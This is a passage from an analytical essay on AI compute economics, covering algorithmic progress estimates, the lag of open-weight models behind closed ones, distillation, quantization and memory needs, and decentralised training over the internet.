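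### Cyberattacks, science and office work

Both kinds of measure apply to cyberattacks. Some harms depend only on whether a model passes a threshold, such as reliably helping someone exploit a known software flaw or automating a phishing campaign. Fogelson and colleagues expect fixed-budget developers to reach many such thresholds eventually. But there is no obvious ceiling on how many targets an attacker can hit at once or how fast an attack can move.

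When a defender can respond, an attacker's success depends on how capable their model is relative to the defender's. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their lead to find and fix software flaws before people with weaker models can exploit them. If they do, cheap models should be most dangerous to organisations that are slow to install the fixes, while attacks on well-defended targets would still need a model close to the frontier. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one designed.

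Science looks more favourable to the leaders. Discovery has no highest score, problems get harder without any visible limit, and much of the credit goes to whoever solves one first. Even if two models are almost equally good, the slightly better one may keep solving problems first. Fogelson and colleagues point out that their theorems don't cover such rewards, because the rewards depend on rank.

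But a scientist doesn't always need a general-purpose model. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. That equals the starting budget in the $1,000 example and is about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3 in the same year. A small laboratory with a good narrow problem can still do important work, even if large developers dominate research that requires a broad range of skills.

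Much office work reaches a point where a better model adds little. An invoice is either right or wrong, and a filter that already catches most abusive messages has little room to improve. Cheap models should become good enough for this work, and many buyers will stop paying for more. The exceptions are long projects that a manager would like to delegate entirely, and work done against an opponent. A law firm whose rival uses a better model has a reason to buy it too, even if its own drafts are already excellent.

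No one has measured what share of office work falls on each side. That share strongly affects the leaders' revenue, which funds the growing budgets that both papers assume.

### Do small developers get the same gains?

The $1,000 calculation multiplies everyone's compute by 2.8 each year to account for better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that rate from about 230 models released between 2012 and 2023.

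Newer estimates are mostly higher and very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, when better data and the later stages of training are included. The highest estimate comes from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the minimum compute needed to match an existing level of ability is falling, and finds a weighted average of about 60-fold a year and a median of 16-fold.

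Estimates like these rest on few data points. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply a 244 million-fold (5^12) improvement in compute efficiency a year.

Distillation also inflates the numbers, because researchers usually count only the compute that trained the smaller model, not the compute that trained the larger "teacher" model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability using 3% of the teacher's training compute.

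An algorithm can also help large training runs more than small ones, so a small developer may gain less than a large one from adopting it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A design that uses only part of the model for each token might save about 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

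Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The team includes all three researchers who made the meek-models argument, so they were testing one of their own assumptions. They trained small transformers, the design behind today's language models, and removed later improvements one at a time to see how much more compute the model needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, made a small model 7.9 times more compute-efficient, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

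They trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to a large 2023 training run gives a 352-fold reduction in compute. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of text multiplies that by 3.7, again mostly at large scale, and everything else they counted multiplies it by only 2.6. The total gain between 2012 and 2023 is 3,360-fold. Measured logarithmically, 88% of it comes from the transformer and the balancing rule, the two changes whose benefits depend on scale.

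At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, the total gain may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law would bring from chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the part that doesn't depend on scale is about 9% a year. A small developer who already uses a transformer can't gain again from switching to one, and later changes to the design helped large and small models about equally, and only by a little.

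The weak point is the extrapolation to 2023. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 result depends on extending a curve across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, which Epoch AI suspects accounts for much of the progress. Most other estimates can't show whether progress depends on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for instance, had too few starting models of different sizes to test this.

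*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026) reports an experiment using one published model design and one public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. The researchers trained models on combinations of these with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Using the newest of both gave about a 15-fold gain over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

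This is close to the size of training run that $1,000 bought at the start of the meek-models calculation, so it is a fair replacement for the 2.8. The table repeats that calculation, changing only the yearly gains from algorithms and data.

| Small developer's yearly gain | Leader's yearly gain | Peak gap in loss | Year of peak | Gap in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.20 | 3.3 | 0.09 |
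| 10 | 10 | 0.12 | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| 1.57 | 2.8 | 0.36 | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| 1.57 | 10 | 0.45 | 3.3 | 0.25 |

The leader's rate makes little difference by year ten, because the leader is close to the floor by then whatever its rate. The result depends mainly on how fast the small developer improves. At 1.57 a year, it needs between 18 and 19 years to narrow the gap to 0.09, instead of ten. The gap still closes eventually, as it must under Fogelson and colleagues' theorem, but a developer that needs nearly two decades to catch up may reasonably count as left behind.

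The figure of 1.57 could be too pessimistic. The tests were easy, the podcast's researchers left out text written by other models, and different data might do better on another benchmark. Better data may also be the one kind of progress that favours small developers. Dwarkesh Podcast suggests that a small model has little spare capacity and gains a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb almost anything. Anyone can download the collections used in the experiment, but most of them are selections from the same crawl of the web, and better selection can improve the data only so much.

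Researchers might also have found more algorithms that help small developers if they had looked for them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that algorithms favour large training runs partly because the industry developed them while planning ever larger runs. If compute were scarce for a long time, researchers might focus on small runs instead, as some academic laboratories already do.

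### What the released models show

Data from real models support a split between the frontier and everything below it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. It uses a regression to divide differences in score among training compute, progress shared by the whole field, company-specific advantages, and a remainder specific to each model.

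Compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model at the end of the period, used about 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model at the start. Shared progress over the same period was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. In the regression, all of that gain seems to have come by the first half of 2024, though the margins of error are wide.

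Below the frontier, by contrast, small developers quickly caught up with where the leaders had been. The compute needed to score 15% (after a correction for guessing) fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small ones. This catching up is the access effect. The leaders also improved (the performance effect), mostly by using more chips. The lag in months between the best downloadable models and the frontier is a different measurement, since large companies train many of those models.

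The estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5 is uncertain because OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute and the figure comes from an outside website. If the true number were a tenth of that, compute would still have grown 500-fold, far more than shared progress. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the website's estimates and again found that compute mattered most. A more serious limitation is that they excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have driven much of the progress since.

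Leading companies may also have better secret methods. In the regression, Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much, but Microsoft's models in the sample were mostly small. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the estimated advantage is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. These data suggest that company secrets have helped more with making good small models than with improving the most advanced ones.

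That could change, because secrecy has increased. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 when it released the model in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect new methods to spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and people changing jobs. These routes all take time, and a small developer will usually be the last to benefit.

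### Learning beyond the text

The $1,000 calculation depends on a link between loss and ability that reinforcement learning weakens. According to OpenAI figures cited in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), the company's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 predicted text about equally well, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Two developers' models could therefore have the same loss while one is far more capable.

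Reinforcement learning has ceilings of its own, which might seem to favour small developers. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) describes a typical run with this curve, where R is the model's score and C the compute spent on the run:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

The score starts at R₀ and rises towards a ceiling A. It is halfway between the two when C reaches C_mid, and B sets how steeply it rises. If everyone trained on the same exercises, small developers would approach the same A. But better exercises and better answer-checking programs can raise A. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including environments for reinforcement learning. A rival on a fixed budget is then trying to match leaders who have already raised their A.

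Even in ordinary text prediction, loss has recently started to fall faster, whereas the calculation has the leader's loss falling by less each year (see the table for the $1,000 budget). OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

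The data cover less than a year, from one company and on one kind of text, and the floor for code may be lower than for ordinary prose. A new method could also reach everyone else within months, which would speed up small developers too. To find out, someone would have to measure cheap models on the same code, but OpenAI has published figures only for its own models.

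## How far behind are the models anyone can download, and what can run them?

A small developer doesn't have to catch up alone if someone else gives away a strong model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that it scored 337 on an index of many tests, a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

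Raschka measures this capability lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high as the open one and counting the days since its release. When Moonshot published the weights on November 4, the lag was 64 days. It then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. Lags always rise gradually like this and then drop suddenly, so a figure for a single date can mislead. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1.

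### How an index turns test scores into months

Epoch AI averages the lag of downloadable models over many days. It found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, for January 2023 to October 2025. For January to May 2026, the lag was four months, or 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11).

No single test can compare models over several years, because old tests become too easy and new ones start out too hard. The index therefore borrows a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for how well a model should do on a benchmark:

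expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models close to its level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three numbers together from a large table of scores, so a model can be on the index without taking every test. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

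An 8-point gap between two models can look large or small, depending on the benchmark. Suppose one model is 4 points below a benchmark's difficulty and the other is 4 points above it. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with an α of 0.21, their expected scores are 30% and 70%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with an α of 0.08, their expected scores are 42% and 58%.

Converting the points to months requires another judgement, about when an open-weight model counts as level with a closed one. For each day, Epoch AI finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. It resamples the test scores many times and counts the open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, so a model that is probably weaker can pass. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed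 model's, the average lag in early 2026 grows from four months to six.

The 8-point gap also suggests a lag of more than four months. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical method in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*, but hasn't yet published a new average lag.

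### Why the estimates differ

Other measurements of the lag range from about four to ten months. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks, some public and some private. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* look only at hacking, and Barry's uses a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of task a model can finish.

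| What the test measures | Source | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 4–6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 8–10 |
| Short hacking tasks | AISI | July 2026 | 4 |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | AISI | July 2026 | just under 7 |
| Length of software task | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 |
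| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 |
| Cyber index | Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 |

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open software and presents open AI as a way to stop one company from controlling the technology, so it has an interest in reporting a short lag. But its figure is close to Epoch AI's headline number, and the same report includes results that favour closed models. For instance, in expert-graded professional work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, so graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

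The large difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that developers of open-weight models train, deliberately or not, on questions like the public ones, which is harder to do when the questions are secret. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows a similar pattern. It beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 65.7% to 58.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. But it came only 13th on Agent Arena, which ranked it on more than 17,500 sessions in which users gave it real jobs, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site ITHome. It was still the highest-ranked open-weight model there.

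Measured lags also leave out models that companies haven't released. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Anthropic may have finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the public could use Claude Fable 5. OpenAI waited 218 days after finishing GPT-4 to release it. Developers of open models also take time to test them, so we can't just add these delays to the measured lag. But if public releases are three or four months apart, the lag between laboratories could easily be longer.

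Other errors may make the lag look longer than it is. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and those companies' software may slightly impair the models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and has access to most of its problems, which could raise the scores of OpenAI's models. AISI did little to tune the open-weight models it tested, so it probably underestimated them slightly. These errors could explain part of the eight-to-ten-month lag on private benchmarks. Even so, a lag of six months or more on unfamiliar work fits the evidence better than a lag of three months.

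It is harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (June 2026), Dborin drew a straight line through the lags on one popular index and found that it reached zero on December 3. Dborin didn't believe the forecast, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On December 3, Raschka's lag was 93 days.

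Cloutier and colleagues instead see a cycle in which a leading company discovers something new, such as models that reason at length, and stays ahead until the others work out how to copy it. They find that the time open-weight models take to match the first closed model of each era has halved with each new era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the current era of AI agents. But they took six months to match GPT-5.2, the other leading model of late 2025, and if the current era is measured from that model, the time no longer halves. The pattern is also based on only three eras.

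AISI found that open-weight models' lag in cyber capabilities fell from 6–10 months in most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that their lag in general capabilities has grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. These mixed results don't support a forecast that open-weight models will soon catch up.

Defenders also can't tell from a lag in months what an open-weight model can do. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Barry's cyber index, was six to seven months behind. Yet Epoch AI found in October that it turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

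### How followers keep up

The companies behind these models have far fewer chips than the leaders. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Moonshot used an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, while OpenAI may have used about 11 times as much for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 2 points below it on Epoch AI's index.

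One way to catch up is to copy methods. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model in 2024, several laboratories produced their own within months. A small academic team got close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, the protein-folding model, seven months after its release. Copying still takes time, because a new training run may last three months even when a company knows exactly what to do. MiniMax and Zhipu spend more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests they can't get everything they need by imitation.

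Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because it needs a stronger model to learn from. In its original form, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. A company that sells access to its model usually withholds most of these probabilities, but its rivals can instead send the model many questions and train on the answers. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

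Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of training models on Claude's answers. American AI companies want Washington to regulate the practice, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026).

*Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates, from patchy evidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold, across a broad range of abilities. Companies can also keep their best models private so that followers can't copy them. Besides good examples, a model needs practice at long tasks, with feedback on what worked. Moonshot provided this practice on a large scale for Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further with reinforcement learning across hundreds of areas of work.

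Compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If better algorithms and data add another threefold, effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year. By a rough calculation, a developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods is then ln 10 ÷ ln 15 = 0.85 years behind, or about ten months. With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold for algorithms and data, the lag is about seven months. This is close to the lag on private benchmarks, so followers can keep up this well without being cleverer than the leaders, as long as they learn the leaders' methods quickly and keep increasing their own compute.

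The second part may get harder for Chinese companies, because US export controls limit which chips they can buy. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, which uses Chinese chips, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad or smuggle them in, so comparing these two sites doesn't measure the overall gap between the countries. If that gap widens to 30-fold, the same calculation gives a lag of 10 to 15 months.

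### How much do open weights decentralise?

Very few companies train leading open-weight models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of important releases, and all four of its 2026 entries come from two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot. Alibaba and DeepSeek are the other large Chinese developers. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

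Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI, so outsiders can't retrace how the companies made the models. Some smaller developers, including the American research institute Ai2 and a public consortium in Switzerland, do publish their data and code, but their models aren't at the frontier.

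Licences add other limits. Lambert notes that a company running Kimi K3 as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.2 lets people use and sell the model freely, but its licence for GLM-5.3, released two months later, requires a security review for companies with more than $10 billion. Courts haven't tested most of these conditions.

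Developers can also stop publishing weights. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open AI was "the path forward", but by early 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next generation of models closed. It then said it would eventually release open versions, and has since published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Alibaba has moved towards closed releases, while the Chinese search company Baidu abandoned closed models after DeepSeek's success. Xi Jinping spoke strongly in favour of open models in July 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, which makes a sudden Chinese withdrawal less likely for now. A government can change its position, particularly if it starts to see the models as a military asset.

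Raschka's figures suggest that if Chinese companies had kept their latest models closed, Amazon's Ergo would have been the best open-weight model on December 3, and the lag would have been 177 days instead of 93. If every company stopped releasing open-weight models, the lag would grow by a month every month, and after a year Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about 15 months behind.

Open weights decentralise the running of models. A hospital can keep its data on its own machines, and a business can keep using a version it likes after the developer stops offering it. Hosting companies can compete to offer the same model, so its developer has less control over the price. DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output by between 2.3 and 4.6 times in August, but customers could look for another company running the same weights. However, AISI emphasises that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its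 weights are released, and that users can often remove its safeguards.

Two sites where people find open-weight models also have new owners. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that Nvidia bought the hosting site Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion in September, and that the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter, a marketplace offering access to hundreds of models. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, now owns the largest library of open models, though it has less control over them than Anthropic has over Claude because other sites could host the same files.

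### Fitting a model into memory

Someone who downloads a model also needs a machine with enough memory to hold it. The weights alone take:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often store each of a model's weights in 16 bits, or two bytes. A model with 72 billion weights then needs 144 gigabytes (GB) of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. At 4 bits per weight, it needs 36 GB.

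Storing the weights with fewer bits is called quantization. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so software divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. If the scale is 0.1, the software stores a weight of 0.234 as the whole number 2 and reads it back as 0.2. This rounding slightly changes the model's answers. Most models tolerate it well at 8 bits and reasonably well at 4, but below that the errors usually become serious. The scales also take up space, so real files are a little larger than the formula predicts.

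The best open-weight models are much too big for a home computer, even with their weights stored at 4 bits each. Kimi K3.1 Pro, like Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Nvidia's RTX 5090, one of the most powerful gaming graphics cards, has 32 GB of memory, so it would take 44 of them just to hold the 4-bit weights.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model. Its weights form many separate blocks, called experts, and a small part of the model selects which ones to use for each token. Each token uses only about 104 billion parameters, or 4% of the total, so it takes about 1/27 of the computation that using all the weights would. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay readily available, and the design saves hardly any memory.

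Using only some of a model's parameters for each token helps a small machine run the model faster, provided the whole model fits in memory. To produce a token, a computer has to read all the weights in use from memory, and this usually limits its speed. An ordinary model with 35 billion parameters takes 17.5 GB at 4 bits, so a laptop that can read 100 GB a second can produce at most about 6 tokens a second. If the model uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, the laptop reads 1.5 GB per token and can produce up to about 67 tokens a second.

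Long conversations need extra memory because a model stores intermediate results for every token it has read. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B stores about 164,000 numbers per token (80 layers × 8 pairs of vectors per layer × 2 vectors per pair × 128 numbers per vector). At 16 bits each, the numbers for 100,000 tokens take about 33 GB, nearly as much as the model's weights at 4 bits. Newer designs need less. Moonshot replaced part of the attention mechanism in Kimi K3.1 Pro to save memory, because the model can handle about a million tokens at once. But an AI agent that works for hours, reading documents and code, still needs much more memory than a chatbot answering short questions.

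### From a server to a phone

Servers with eight AI chips are at the top of the range. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, too little for Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits, while eight of the newer B300s have 2.3 terabytes, which is enough. A university or medium-sized company could buy or rent such a server, but few individuals could. Mozilla found in September that the best model it lists for a single server scored 10 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used general ranking, and that the best for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. The best open-weight model of any size scored 3 points below the closed leader.

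Smaller models do well partly because companies distil larger ones into them. DeepSeek, for example, trained several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on answers from its larger model R1. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports these versions' scores on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a test of graduate-level science (GPQA). The memory figures come from the formula above.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
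|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 336 GB | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 16 GB | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 7 GB | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 0.8 GB | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter version needs a twentieth of R1's memory and scores only 3 percentage points lower on MATH, but 9 points lower on the science test. Small models can store fewer facts, so they fall further behind when a question depends on knowledge as well as reasoning. The smallest version, which would fit on almost any phone, solves most MATH problems but only about a third as many AIME problems as R1.

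In the best-known estimate, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a single gaming card trailed the frontier by a year or less. According to a copy of the text kept by Longterm Wiki, the lag was 6 to 12 months for models run on an RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. Epoch AI counted models of up to 40 billion parameters and warned that the lag in real use might be longer, because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks.

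Epoch AI hasn't published an update, but its index allows a rough one. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 when it came out in February 2026. A model of that size fits on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to pass that score, in April 2025, about ten months earlier. Given the uncertainty in the score, the gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 months, and the 4-bit version would probably do slightly worse than the hosted one. This is still decent evidence that the "year or less" gap held into 2026.

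Tunguz, an investor, gives a much shorter lag of three to four months for laptops, and 23 months for phones. The phone figure compares GPT-4o with Gemma 4 E4B, a free model from Google, on HumanEval. This benchmark tests whether a model can write single, short functions in code, and it no longer separates good models from excellent ones. A phone model that matches GPT-4o on it may be much worse at a long conversation or an obscure question. The laptop figure is hard to believe because the best open-weight models of any size are also about three to four months behind.

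Many local uses don't need a frontier model, though. Mozilla describes East African farmers who check cassava plants for disease with a phone's camera and no internet connection. One programmer, commenting on *How far behind are open models?*, sometimes uses a 27-billion-parameter model instead of Claude Opus 4.6 because having to supervise the model closely helps them keep understanding the code.

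### Mainframes and personal computers

People who expect AI to move onto personal devices often compare it with the history of computing. In the 1960s and 1970s, many users shared a single mainframe, a large and expensive computer. Then chips became cheap enough for people to own computers, and most everyday work moved onto those. If a $2,500 graphics card can run last year's best AI, perhaps most everyday AI use will move out of data centres in the same way.

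The comparison works well for tasks that stay the same. A model that can summarise letters or sort invoices this year will still be able to next year, on cheaper hardware. Privacy and poor internet connections give people reasons to run it themselves.

It works less well for AI agents, because people keep giving them longer jobs. Mozilla estimates that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. Claude Opus 4.6 finishes half of 12-hour tasks, so an open model that far behind would finish half of 7-hour ones. A model that fits on a laptop would be further behind, and it would also be slow. The laptop in the earlier example would need more than four hours to write a million tokens with the mixture-of-experts model and about two days with the ordinary one. A data centre can split a job among many copies of a model and finish it much sooner.

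Data centres also have a cost advantage that mainframes lost. A data-centre chip can read a block of weights from memory once and use it for many customers' tokens, while a laptop reads the same weights for one person. Mixture-of-experts models increase this advantage, since a service needs many customers to keep all the experts in use. A personal device may still be cheaper for someone who already owns it, but buying one just to run AI means paying for hardware that sits idle most of the day.

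High memory prices could also slow a move to personal devices. Data centres and consumer devices compete for memory chips, so a rush to build data centres can make personal devices more expensive. This needn't last, since memory prices have often fallen sharply when manufacturers built more factories after a shortage.

Open-weight models have still become very popular with developers. Their share of the tokens passing through Vercel, a company that connects applications to AI models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to Gillin. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly tokens on OpenRouter in July. By August, open-weight models held eight of the top ten places.

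Price is one reason. AISI found that, on hacking tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices.

These figures cover only certain customers. Developers who use OpenRouter want to compare models and save money, while most Claude users don't go through it. Counting tokens also favours cheap models, because people can afford to use more of them. So open-weight models can lead on OpenRouter even though Menlo Ventures estimates that three closed providers receive most of what American enterprises spend.

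The figures also don't show AI moving onto personal devices. Vercel and OpenRouter count requests sent over the internet to models running elsewhere, usually in data centres. Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. None of these totals include models run offline on a laptop, so local use could be larger than it looks.

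A survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData found that 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to make it into a finished product. The most common difficulty, named by 27% of developers, was the cost of infrastructure or computing, and only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla blames a lack of good tools, but the answers also fit a simpler explanation, that free models still need expensive hardware.

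## Can many separate computers train a large model over the internet?

People who download a model still depend on the company that trained it. They would depend on it less if many individuals and small firms could pool their chips and train a model together over the internet. Several groups have done this, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Getting enough chips now looks harder than coping with slow connections. Slow connections used to look like the main obstacle, but engineers have found many ways to send less data.

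### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The simplest way to divide training among machines is data parallelism. Each machine holds a full copy of the model and reads a different share of the text. After each batch, it calculates a gradient, which is a list with one adjustment for each weight in the model. The machines average their gradients and all apply the result, so their copies stay identical. A large model has so many weights that the machines must exchange a huge amount of data after every batch.

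Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long this would take on home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. The example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 32 bits for each number. Each machine has to send a gradient and receive the average, hence the 2:

time per update = 2 × (671 × 10^9) × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 8 days

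Training on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million takes about 235,000 updates, so the run would last about 5,000 years. Each exchange would take less than ten minutes only if the model had about 600 million parameters or fewer.

Data centres avoid the problem with much faster links. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) puts their speed at about 500 gigabits a second, 2,500 times the 200 megabits a second he assumes for the internet. Long, who founded Pluralis, a company that builds decentralised training systems, argued that no basic technical barrier prevented training over the internet.

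### Sending less

One remedy is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each machine takes many training steps alone before it contacts the others. If M machines start a round with the weights θ_old, and machine m ends it with θ_m, the shared update is:

Δ = (1 ÷ M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and two machines move it to 0.46 and 0.48. They lowered it by 0.04 and 0.02, so the average change, Δ, is 0.03. The simplest version of OuterOpt subtracts Δ, which gives 0.47, the average of the two machines' weights. DiLoCo also adds momentum, so the weight moves a little further if earlier rounds pushed it in the same direction. This gives a much better model than plain averaging.

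Epoch AI reports that machines can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. That alone would shorten the 5,000 years of communication to about ten. But the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which wastes more compute the more machines there are. Going from one machine to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 machines would need about six times the compute of a single data centre. Nobody has tested that extrapolation with anywhere near 10,000 machines.

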